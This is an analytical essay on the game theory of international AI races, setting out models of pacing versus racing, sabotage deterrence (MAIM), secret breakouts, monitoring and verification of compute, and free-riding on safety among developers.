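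Low risk forces firms to race because the worst a rival can do to a racing firm is to race as well. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself the payoff from a joint race. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, one of them will break away. The threat of a race won't deter it, because it already prefers a joint race to pacing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing from a tie on the threshold is the only subgame-perfect outcome.

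In the middle region the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing. For their grim-trigger result, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the risk never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, so racing remains the best reply to racing at any distance above safety. The risk in the numerical example has no upper limit, but with an effective hazard of 0.9, racing is still the best reply to racing there.

Above the upper cutoff, the threat of a renewed race is not credible, since a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never stops racing. But pacing no longer depends on the threat, because the danger is so great that a firm would lose by racing even if its rival kept pacing.

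This is more encouraging than a game of chicken, but it depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If two racing blocs are much more likely to cause a disaster than one, perhaps because each could have its own accident, a threat to rejoin the race is less believable than in their model.

Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk is constant above the threshold and profits grow quickly enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. Both earn more than they would by pacing, and both accept the danger. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that an agreement the companies like keeps frontier development safe.

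Restraint works differently when firms can't resume development after stopping. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models this case and assumes that only further development is dangerous. At some point, more progress isn't worth the risk to a firm even if its rival has already stopped. If the firms observe each other perfectly, development never goes past that point in equilibrium, because the first firm to stop knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

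The leader's problem in the earlier example disappears because its rival has no reason to go on alone. A pause in AI development is easy to reverse, so a bloc that wanted this effect would have to give up something expensive to rebuild, such as its largest training clusters.

### Safety progress and patience

Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing. The figures below come from applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example, changing one number at a time.

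| Case | Effective hazard | Cutoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.90 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Both |
| Safety advances at 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Pacing only |
| Discount rate of 2 instead of 3 | 1.12 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, which by itself would encourage racing. But it also lets a pacing firm grow almost as fast as a racing one. The second effect is stronger in the model because Fudenberg and Koh assume that risk rises no more than proportionally with how far capability exceeds safety.

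Even very fast safety progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. In the example, risk rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance. If risk rose by less than 4, racing would remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress came to full speed.

A patient firm is deterred more by the threat of a race because it gives more weight to the later years, when the frontier is furthest from safety and the risk is highest. If the risk jumped to a fixed level just above the threshold and stayed there, patience would make no difference. In the six-monthly game, patience mattered for a different reason: the firm that broke restraint had a whole period alone before its punishment began. Here the rival responds at once, but Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if capabilities stay hidden for a while.

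Firms in this model accept alarming risks. Suppose joint racing raises both firms' profits by 50 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing then requires an effective hazard of at least 25 percent a year, so the firms would race under a yearly risk of 20 percent. They would accept that risk because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted losses to society.

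The paper models firms and only suggests that its results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government has more to lose than profits, which should make it more cautious, but it may also fear a rival's lead more than a company does. A higher *β* lowers the first cutoff, so pacing becomes possible at lower risk, but it doesn't change the upper cutoff, so a race is still possible.

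The division into three regions has a precedent in the work of The Anh Han and colleagues, who from 2019 modelled populations of developers who copy whichever strategy earns more and can skip safety precautions to move faster. Unsafe development spread at low risk and safe development at high risk. At intermediate risk, unsafe development spread even though everyone would have been better off with safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar game, in which two players who always take precautions earn 59 on average and two who never do earn 68 if nothing goes wrong. Once the chance of losing everything exceeds 13 percent, two players who never take precautions earn less on average than two who always do.

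### Sabotage as an alternative threat

A bloc could instead threaten to damage its rival's project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each be ready to disable any project that seemed about to give the other superintelligence. They might begin with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and escalate to strikes on data centres if necessary.

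Sabotage slows frontier AI development, which gives it one clear advantage over a renewed race. A bloc terrified of a catastrophe would be reluctant to punish a breach by racing, but would have strong reason to stop the bloc that committed it.

The timing differs from nuclear deterrence, where the threatened retaliation comes after a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a nuclear first strike that succeeds with probability *π* and otherwise brings retaliation that causes a loss of *D*. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, the strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds (1 − *π*)*D*/*π*. If *D* is 100, the gain must exceed 100 when the chance of success is 50 percent, and 900 when it is 10 percent. The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI, because the loser has no credible second strike.

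Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in that it relies on preemption, where a state disrupts a dangerous project before it succeeds. The threat therefore works only while there is still time to disrupt the project.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for such attacks: US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, US cyber sabotage against North Korea, and Allied sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War. But Iran and North Korea were far weaker than their attackers, and Germany was already at war with the Allies. None of these cases shows how a nuclear-armed superpower would respond to a peacetime attack on its most valuable industry.

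*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead. Delaney puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

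The threat is fragile because its steps depend on each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate, and the United States can strengthen that expectation by promising retaliation. American leaders might also mistake a Chinese warning for a bluff, since, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. Small attacks could show that a warning is serious, but each one also gives the other side a reason to respond.

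Sabotage also might not work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

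Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are easier to disrupt than that. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. A country could protect itself, but that would take time and money away from its AI development.

If sabotage only causes delay, a bloc may have to threaten something worse. MIRI distinguishes denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, from punishment, which makes its owner regret it even if it succeeds. Attacking military or civilian targets outside the AI industry would hurt more than attacking a training run, but it would also be much more likely to start a war, so the threat would be harder to believe.

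Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different objection. They argue that a country loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. This is persuasive if only one side has to stop. In a mutual pause, though, a bloc that breaks the agreement also loses its rival's restraint, which it would have kept by complying. The threat of sabotage is therefore a better deterrent when it enforces an agreement than when there is no agreement.

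Deterrence also requires rivals to have some idea of what will trigger an attack. Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* with Delaney, argues that AI development has no line as clear as a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as a red line. They add that vague lines can deter too, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response.

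MIRI considers automated research a trigger that comes too late, because little time may remain between it and a decisive advantage. It would set the trigger much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The earlier trigger seems better, because construction takes years and a mistaken attack is less likely when neither side is in a hurry.

Sabotage also conflicts with other safety measures. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work might advise companies against the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and disrupt them without missiles. But weak security would also let those rivals steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier to build. They also acknowledge that a race without deterrence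 raises the risk of war, so the danger of escalation isn't a reason to prefer racing.

Some analysts would rather reduce what a state loses by coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends greater resilience.

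Fudenberg and Koh's example gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose resilience lowers a firm's gain from its own progress, *α*, from 2 to 1.5 and its loss from its rival's progress, *β*, from 1 to 0.5. The effective hazard stays at 0.9 because it depends on *α* − *β*. But the upper cutoff falls from 1.0 to 0.75, below the hazard, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

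## How long can restraint last if a bloc could advance in secret?

A bloc can respond to a breach, by racing or by sabotage, only after noticing it. In most of the models so far, each side can see the other's capability at all times. In practice, developers keep their strongest AI systems in-house for months before release, and a government that wanted to cheat would hide much more.

Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their model of two firms and a moving safety threshold. A new model stays hidden for a fixed lag *L* and then goes on sale. Until then it earns nothing and poses no danger. A firm that stops pacing and starts racing can therefore do so undetected for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out, the firm is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead, where *g* is the safe speed as a fraction of full speed. If the safe speed is half of full speed and the lag is a year, the lead is six months of full-speed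 progress. The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the gap never closes. A longer lag makes this permanent lead bigger and breaking out more tempting.

As before, pacing is impossible when risk is below the model's lower cutoff, and above the upper cutoff it is an equilibrium however long the lag. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is below a limit. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the profits in their earlier example, assuming that risk is constant whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold.

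| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |

A lag of a few months matters only when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. These figures use the same ten-year scale as before. If everything happened five times as fast, the risks would be five times as high and the limits would be a fifth as long.

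The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful, because a company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research benefits at once and may endanger everyone just as soon. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside the companies.

Faster detection can also undermine restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the delay is usually very long, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time. If the delay is usually shorter, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, then restore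 it as detection gets faster still.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates the length of the response window between a leading country and a follower. His scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from the first point to the second. The proposed pause comes at the start and lasts 36 months.

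The follower advances by doing its own research and by absorbing knowledge from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast while the leader is far ahead and stops when there is nothing left to copy.

Suppose the follower is six units behind and keeps pace with the leader at one unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower doesn't draw level after six months. By then it has covered about four units and slowed to 0.45 a month. It needs another six months for the rest. In general, if *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is

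ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

which here is ln(5)/0.133, or 12 months.

Gan's full version also lets computing power grow and lets better models speed up research. Given a six-month lead and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the true share, and in the simpler formula diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of progress if the lead were four months and 58 percent if it were eight.

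A leader can lengthen its safety margin by leaking less. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to pause. Each places a value *Y* on survival and a further value *Z* on strategic control, of which it receives a share *χ*. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, its payoff is

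(1 − *p*)(*Y* + *χZ*) − cost

In the example, *Y* is 1 and *Z* is 4. The countries split control equally if both pause or both race, and a country that races alone takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
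| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout that the rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

Inspectors and spies uncover a breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month while it is under way, so the probability that they uncover it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that learns of a breakout in time will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. The country that broke out then gets 1.0 as well.

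Let *q* be the chance of timely detection. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. With a 12-month window, that takes 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring must also be worth its cost to both countries. Each gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* each, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Deterrence needs only 0.0319, so an agreement is possible, and at that rate cooperation is still worth 1.64 to each country after monitoring costs. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the countries could still fail to reach the agreement.

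A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats stands to gain 0.7 and risks losing 1.5. But a government that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either would pay for. The agreement therefore deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but gives little protection against one that is reckless or values control more than its rival realises.

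It also gives little protection against a sceptical country. If one country put the three risks at 2, 5 and 10 percent, Gan's formulas imply that deterring that country would take 0.074 findings a month, but that it would pay for only 0.031.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A country that breaks out later in the pause therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap in less time.

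| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The countries will pay for at most 0.0556 inspection findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.9 months, and the window falls below that at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the cost would leave each country worse off than in a race.

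If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough and cooperation would last through month 31.8. The agreement wouldn't break down then, because so little of the 36-month pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could never begin.

The last workable date would also fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a breach. It would fall just as far if computing power doubled every three months. By comparison, in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years.

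Gan considers one way to make restraint last longer, an agreement that also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. If this cut the risk under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, cooperation would be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5 and would last until month 25.5. An agreement could also limit the supply of chips. Gan takes the growth in chips as given, but it is the only thing in his model that shortens the window, so a pause that froze computing power as well as capability would have no time limit.

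Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it could start at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. If the follower had a quarter of the leader's computing power and still copied nothing, it would have to be at least 4.9 months behind for an agreement to start. China has about a fifth of American computing power and is four to eight months behind, so if its developers relied mainly on their own research, the American lead would be close to the minimum this model requires for a pause.

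### How much to trust the dates

Gan presents month 18.9 as an illustration, not a forecast. He says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. He also chose the monitoring cost, the risks in the game, and a 12-month window for answering a breakout by the leader. If the leader's window shrank as computing power grew, as the follower's does, the last workable date could be month 12.4.

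Gan's most awkward assumption is that the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that raced through the entire 36-month pause would pass the leader but still lose, because the leader would restart on schedule and finish first at month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

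The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous a race is. The takeoff simulation puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 percent if both race and 2.3 percent if both keep the full pause, a much wider difference than in the game. With those figures, a leader that discovered a breach would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement expires at month 0.1.

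We can be much more confident in the direction of Gan's result than in the date. In every case he tries that has a window, the window is shorter at month 24 than at the start. His windows may be too short, though, because he assumes the follower runs its whole national programme at full speed in secret. A programme confined to hidden chips would need longer.

### What happens if only the leader slows down

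Without an agreement, some domestic safety rules could make the world less safe. Gan simulates two of the rules that the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies, a monthly risk ceiling and a delay on the models used for AI research. In the simulations, if the leader has no rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent and the delay lowers it to 68 percent. If a follower is racing behind the leader, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80 percent to 97 percent and the delay raises it to 87 percent.

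Both rules slow the leader mostly at the end of the takeoff, when its models are most dangerous. The leader spends longer at that stage, and the follower, which does less safety research, has time to catch up and add its own risk.

Slowing down early works much better. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety research, the global risk falls to 29 percent. If it instead puts 5 percent of its computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety throughout, the risk falls to 41 percent. Just under 1 percent for capability research would be enough to keep it ahead, but its lead would then be too thin to leave any time for a response.

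These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then defend everyone. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the global risk only from 99 percent in a race to 94 percent. Unilateral restraint then achieves very little unless the follower also becomes more careful.

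### What inspectors could see today

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images can reliably identify data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A 1-megawatt data centre has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

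Using records, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They say that if a government were actively hiding a site, nobody could rule out one with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could watch these few companies, or governments could halt production altogether. The growth in computing power that drives Gan's clock is therefore one of the easier things for an agreement to control.

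Research is the hardest part of AI development to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those advances needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, a number Scher considers effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and testing them properly takes more chips, which makes a secret project easier to find.

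Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so colleagues might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret laboratory. Missing researchers become a less useful sign as AI systems take over the research, since a government can copy an AI system and run it out of sight. Some of the 28 methods aren't ready to use.

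Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reached a similar view of the technology two years earlier. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, whereas most of the technical methods needed years of development. Physical access can often substitute for those methods. They also singled out a fairly simple measure, restricting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. The chips could then be used to answer users' questions, but not efficiently as part of a large training run.

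### Which agreements leave a defector the smallest head start

Chips could also do some of the enforcing. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could either report what the chip is doing or block forbidden work.

They use a simple test of stability. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 and winning the race be worth *W*. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in disaster, and *v* is the chance that the first side to defect wins a race that doesn't, then the agreement is stable if

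*W*(1 − *d*)*v* < 1

When the value of winning, *W*, is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first defector has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If *W* is 2, the limit drops to 56 percent, so even a small head start could break the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie argue that chips that only report forbidden work are probably more stable than chips that block it, even though blocking sounds safer. With chips that only report, a country can start racing as soon as it learns that its rival has cheated. But if the chips enforce rules that neither side can change alone, a country that has secretly found a way around them can race while its rival's chips are still locked.

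Chips that only report leave both sides with large stocks of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement collapses, the resulting race could be extremely fast. Aarne and Petrie would prefer locked chips if a breach lasting only hours could be decisive, but in April 2025 they didn't consider that plausible.

A country might also leave openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre build so far has taken. The notice gives the remaining members time to prepare, which a secret breakout wouldn't. But a much longer notice period could hold members back while a country outside the agreement built a data centre and caught up.

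Finke also favours a fixed term for the initial restrictions, after which a new international organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Gan's model supports a fixed term too, because a follower has no reason to break out if the leader will restart before the follower can catch up. But Finke warns that if developers expect the limits to lapse, they will spend the final months preparing to race.

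### The cost of being watched

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources such as inspectors and equipment, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model may also learn how an existing one works, or where the building is most vulnerable to sabotage.

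In Gan's example, the pause could not start if the loss of secrets raised either country's cost per unit of monitoring by 74 percent. Leaks from the leader would also do damage that this higher cost doesn't capture, because they would speed up diffusion and so shorten the response window that the inspections are meant to protect.

Earlier negotiations ran into similar trouble. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War. It also notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies would probably be at least as protective of their secrets. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering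 with their remote monitoring.

Cryptography might eventually let a company prove what it trained without revealing anything else. However, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), earlier proofs of this kind didn't hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. Scher suggests having an AI system review a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Both blocs would have to trust the reviewer and be sure that nobody had tricked or tampered with it.

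If neither bloc trusts the hardware, Aarne and Petrie propose that each design and make its own security processor. Every AI chip would carry both processors and lock if their outputs disagreed. A hidden flaw in one bloc's processor would then be of little use without a matching flaw in the other's. Both blocs would still need to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings, each made by a different bloc.

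## How many developers will pay for safety that protects everyone?

Inspections can catch a developer that breaks an agreement, but they don't give it a reason to join one. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of free-riding, staying out of an agreement and signing it without complying. A pact between two blocs needs both to sign, so cheating is the main worry. When ten developers share a danger, each may prefer to stay out while the other nine sign.

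### Why developers pay too little

Many people can use a public good at once without depleting it, and nobody can keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and consider whether AI safety is another. A lower risk of catastrophe fits the definition well, since it protects every developer, including those that did nothing to lower it. A club good, such as a satellite network, differs in that its owners can keep people out.

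A developer that pays for a public good gets only its own share of the benefit. Consider ten equal developers, with illustrative numbers. Each unit of safety effort, whoever makes it, is worth *b* to every one of them. An effort of *q* costs the developer that makes it (*c*/2)*q*², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. (A week of additional testing is cheap, but a sixth month of delay is not.)

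A developer acting alone adds effort until the cost of the next unit, *cq*, equals its own gain from that unit, *b*, so it stops at *q* = *b*/*c*. But that unit would be worth 10*b* to the ten developers together, so the best effort for the group is ten times as high. In units of *b*/*c*, each developer contributes 1 instead of 10, and total effort is 10 instead of 100. In units of *b*²/*c*, each gets a payoff of 9.5 instead of 50.

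*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) finds the same proportion for ten equal countries choosing their emissions cuts: they make one-tenth of the best level of cuts. The figure is about 12 percent for countries of realistic sizes. Higher stakes don't change the proportion in the developer model, because doubling *b* would double both the developers' effort and the best level of effort.

Developers can also leave safety to their customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI that other companies adapt for particular uses. If regulators impose a weak safety standard only on those companies, the developer can invest very little in safety, because its customers must make up the difference. The finished products can end up less safe than they would be with no standard.

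### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

So far, we have assumed that everyone's efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution, as a chain depends on its weakest link, and others on the largest, as when one person's success is enough for everybody.

AI safety has examples of all three. If developers look for different flaws in AI systems and publish what they find, everyone's protection depends on the developers' total effort. If several developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a thief needs to steal only one, so protection depends on the least secure developer. And if one developer discovers a reliable way to make AI systems honest and publishes it, everyone can use it, and the second-best method adds little.

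The table applies the ten-developer example to each case. In the weakest-link row, ten equal efforts give the same protection as they would if added up. In the best-shot row, each unit of the highest effort is worth *b* to everyone.

| Safety depends on | AI example | Without an agreement | Best for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Finding and publishing flaws | Each contributes 1 | Each contributes 10 |
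| The lowest effort | Protecting dangerous models from theft | All match each other, anywhere from 0 to 10 | Each contributes 10 |
| The highest effort | Discovering a safety method that others can copy | One contributes 1, the rest nothing | One contributes 10 |

Free-riding disappears in the weakest-link case. A developer that does less than the others lowers protection for all ten, including itself, and the others' efforts can't make up for it. The remaining problem is trust, since nobody gains by doing more than the least careful developer. This is an assurance game with many possible outcomes, including one where nobody does anything.

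The best-shot case resembles the game of chicken, because one developer has to pay and each would rather it were another. Hirshleifer found that, compared with when efforts add up, people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern.

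The weakest-link case is less reassuring when developers differ. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost then sets the level of effort for everyone. Adding parties makes the system less reliable, because the lowest ratio is likely to fall. China's dozens of competing firms are therefore a bigger problem for securing models than for finding flaws, where more contributors can only help. Varian also finds that a legal standard of care gives the parties a level to match. Acting in sequence helps too, because a party that goes first can expect the next to match it. When efforts add up, by contrast, going first may let a party commit to doing little and leave the work to others.

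The same distinction applies to dangers. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), each of two players gains 1 by letting AI systems improve themselves, but doing so imposes an expected loss of *r* on each player. If *r* is 3/4 and the risks add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains 1/4 by going ahead alone, but if both do, each loses 1/2. If *r* is 3/2 and the damage is the same whether one player goes ahead or both do, the game is a stag hunt. Neither wants to start, but once one has, the other gains 1 by following.

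AI risk is probably a mixture of additive and weakest-link risks. Each developer's training runs carry a separate chance of an accident, so those risks add up at least roughly, while theft is closer to the weakest-link case. Free-riding is a serious obstacle where efforts add up, and economists have studied agreements in that case for decades.

### Why agreements stay small

A coalition is usually considered stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. This test comes from research on cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms agree to produce less, which raises the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same higher price without cutting their output, so they earn more than the members.

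Some members may still stay, because a member's departure would also lower the price. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. In their worked example, it has exactly three members whenever there are more than three firms. With ten firms, this cartel barely raises the price. Their formulas give 0.51, compared with 0.50 under free competition and 0.67 if all ten colluded.

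Economists later applied the same test to environmental treaties. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties no third party can enforce can do little when many countries share the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, describe the usual outcome as a chicken game in which a few countries sign and the rest free-ride. The standard models typically produce coalitions of two or three countries, according to the survey in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026).

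The ten developers show why. Suppose *k* of them form a coalition and choose their efforts to maximise their combined payoff. A unit of effort is now worth *kb* to the coalition, so each member contributes *k*. Each outsider still contributes 1. Total effort is *k*² + 10 − *k*, and a member pays *k*²/2 for its share, which leaves it with

*k*²/2 + 10 − *k*

If it leaves, the remaining *k* − 1 members each reduce their effort to *k* − 1. The leaver contributes 1, pays 1/2 and gets

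(*k* − 1)² + 10 − *k* + 1/2

Staying in a coalition of *k* members is at least as good as leaving if *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0. The largest coalition that meets this condition has three members.

| Members | Total effort | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
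| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

A coalition of three raises total effort from 10 to 16, far short of 100. Larger coalitions fail because each member has to contribute more effort. A developer that leaves a coalition of ten saves 49.5 in costs and loses only 18 in safety. With three members, the saving and the loss are both 4, so a member is indifferent between staying and leaving. The total number of developers, *b* and *c* all cancel out of the calculation, so three would still be the limit with a hundred developers or a much greater danger.

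Nordhaus gets a similar result when countries can form separate agreements. Ten equal countries split into five pairs, which together reach a fifth of the efficient level.

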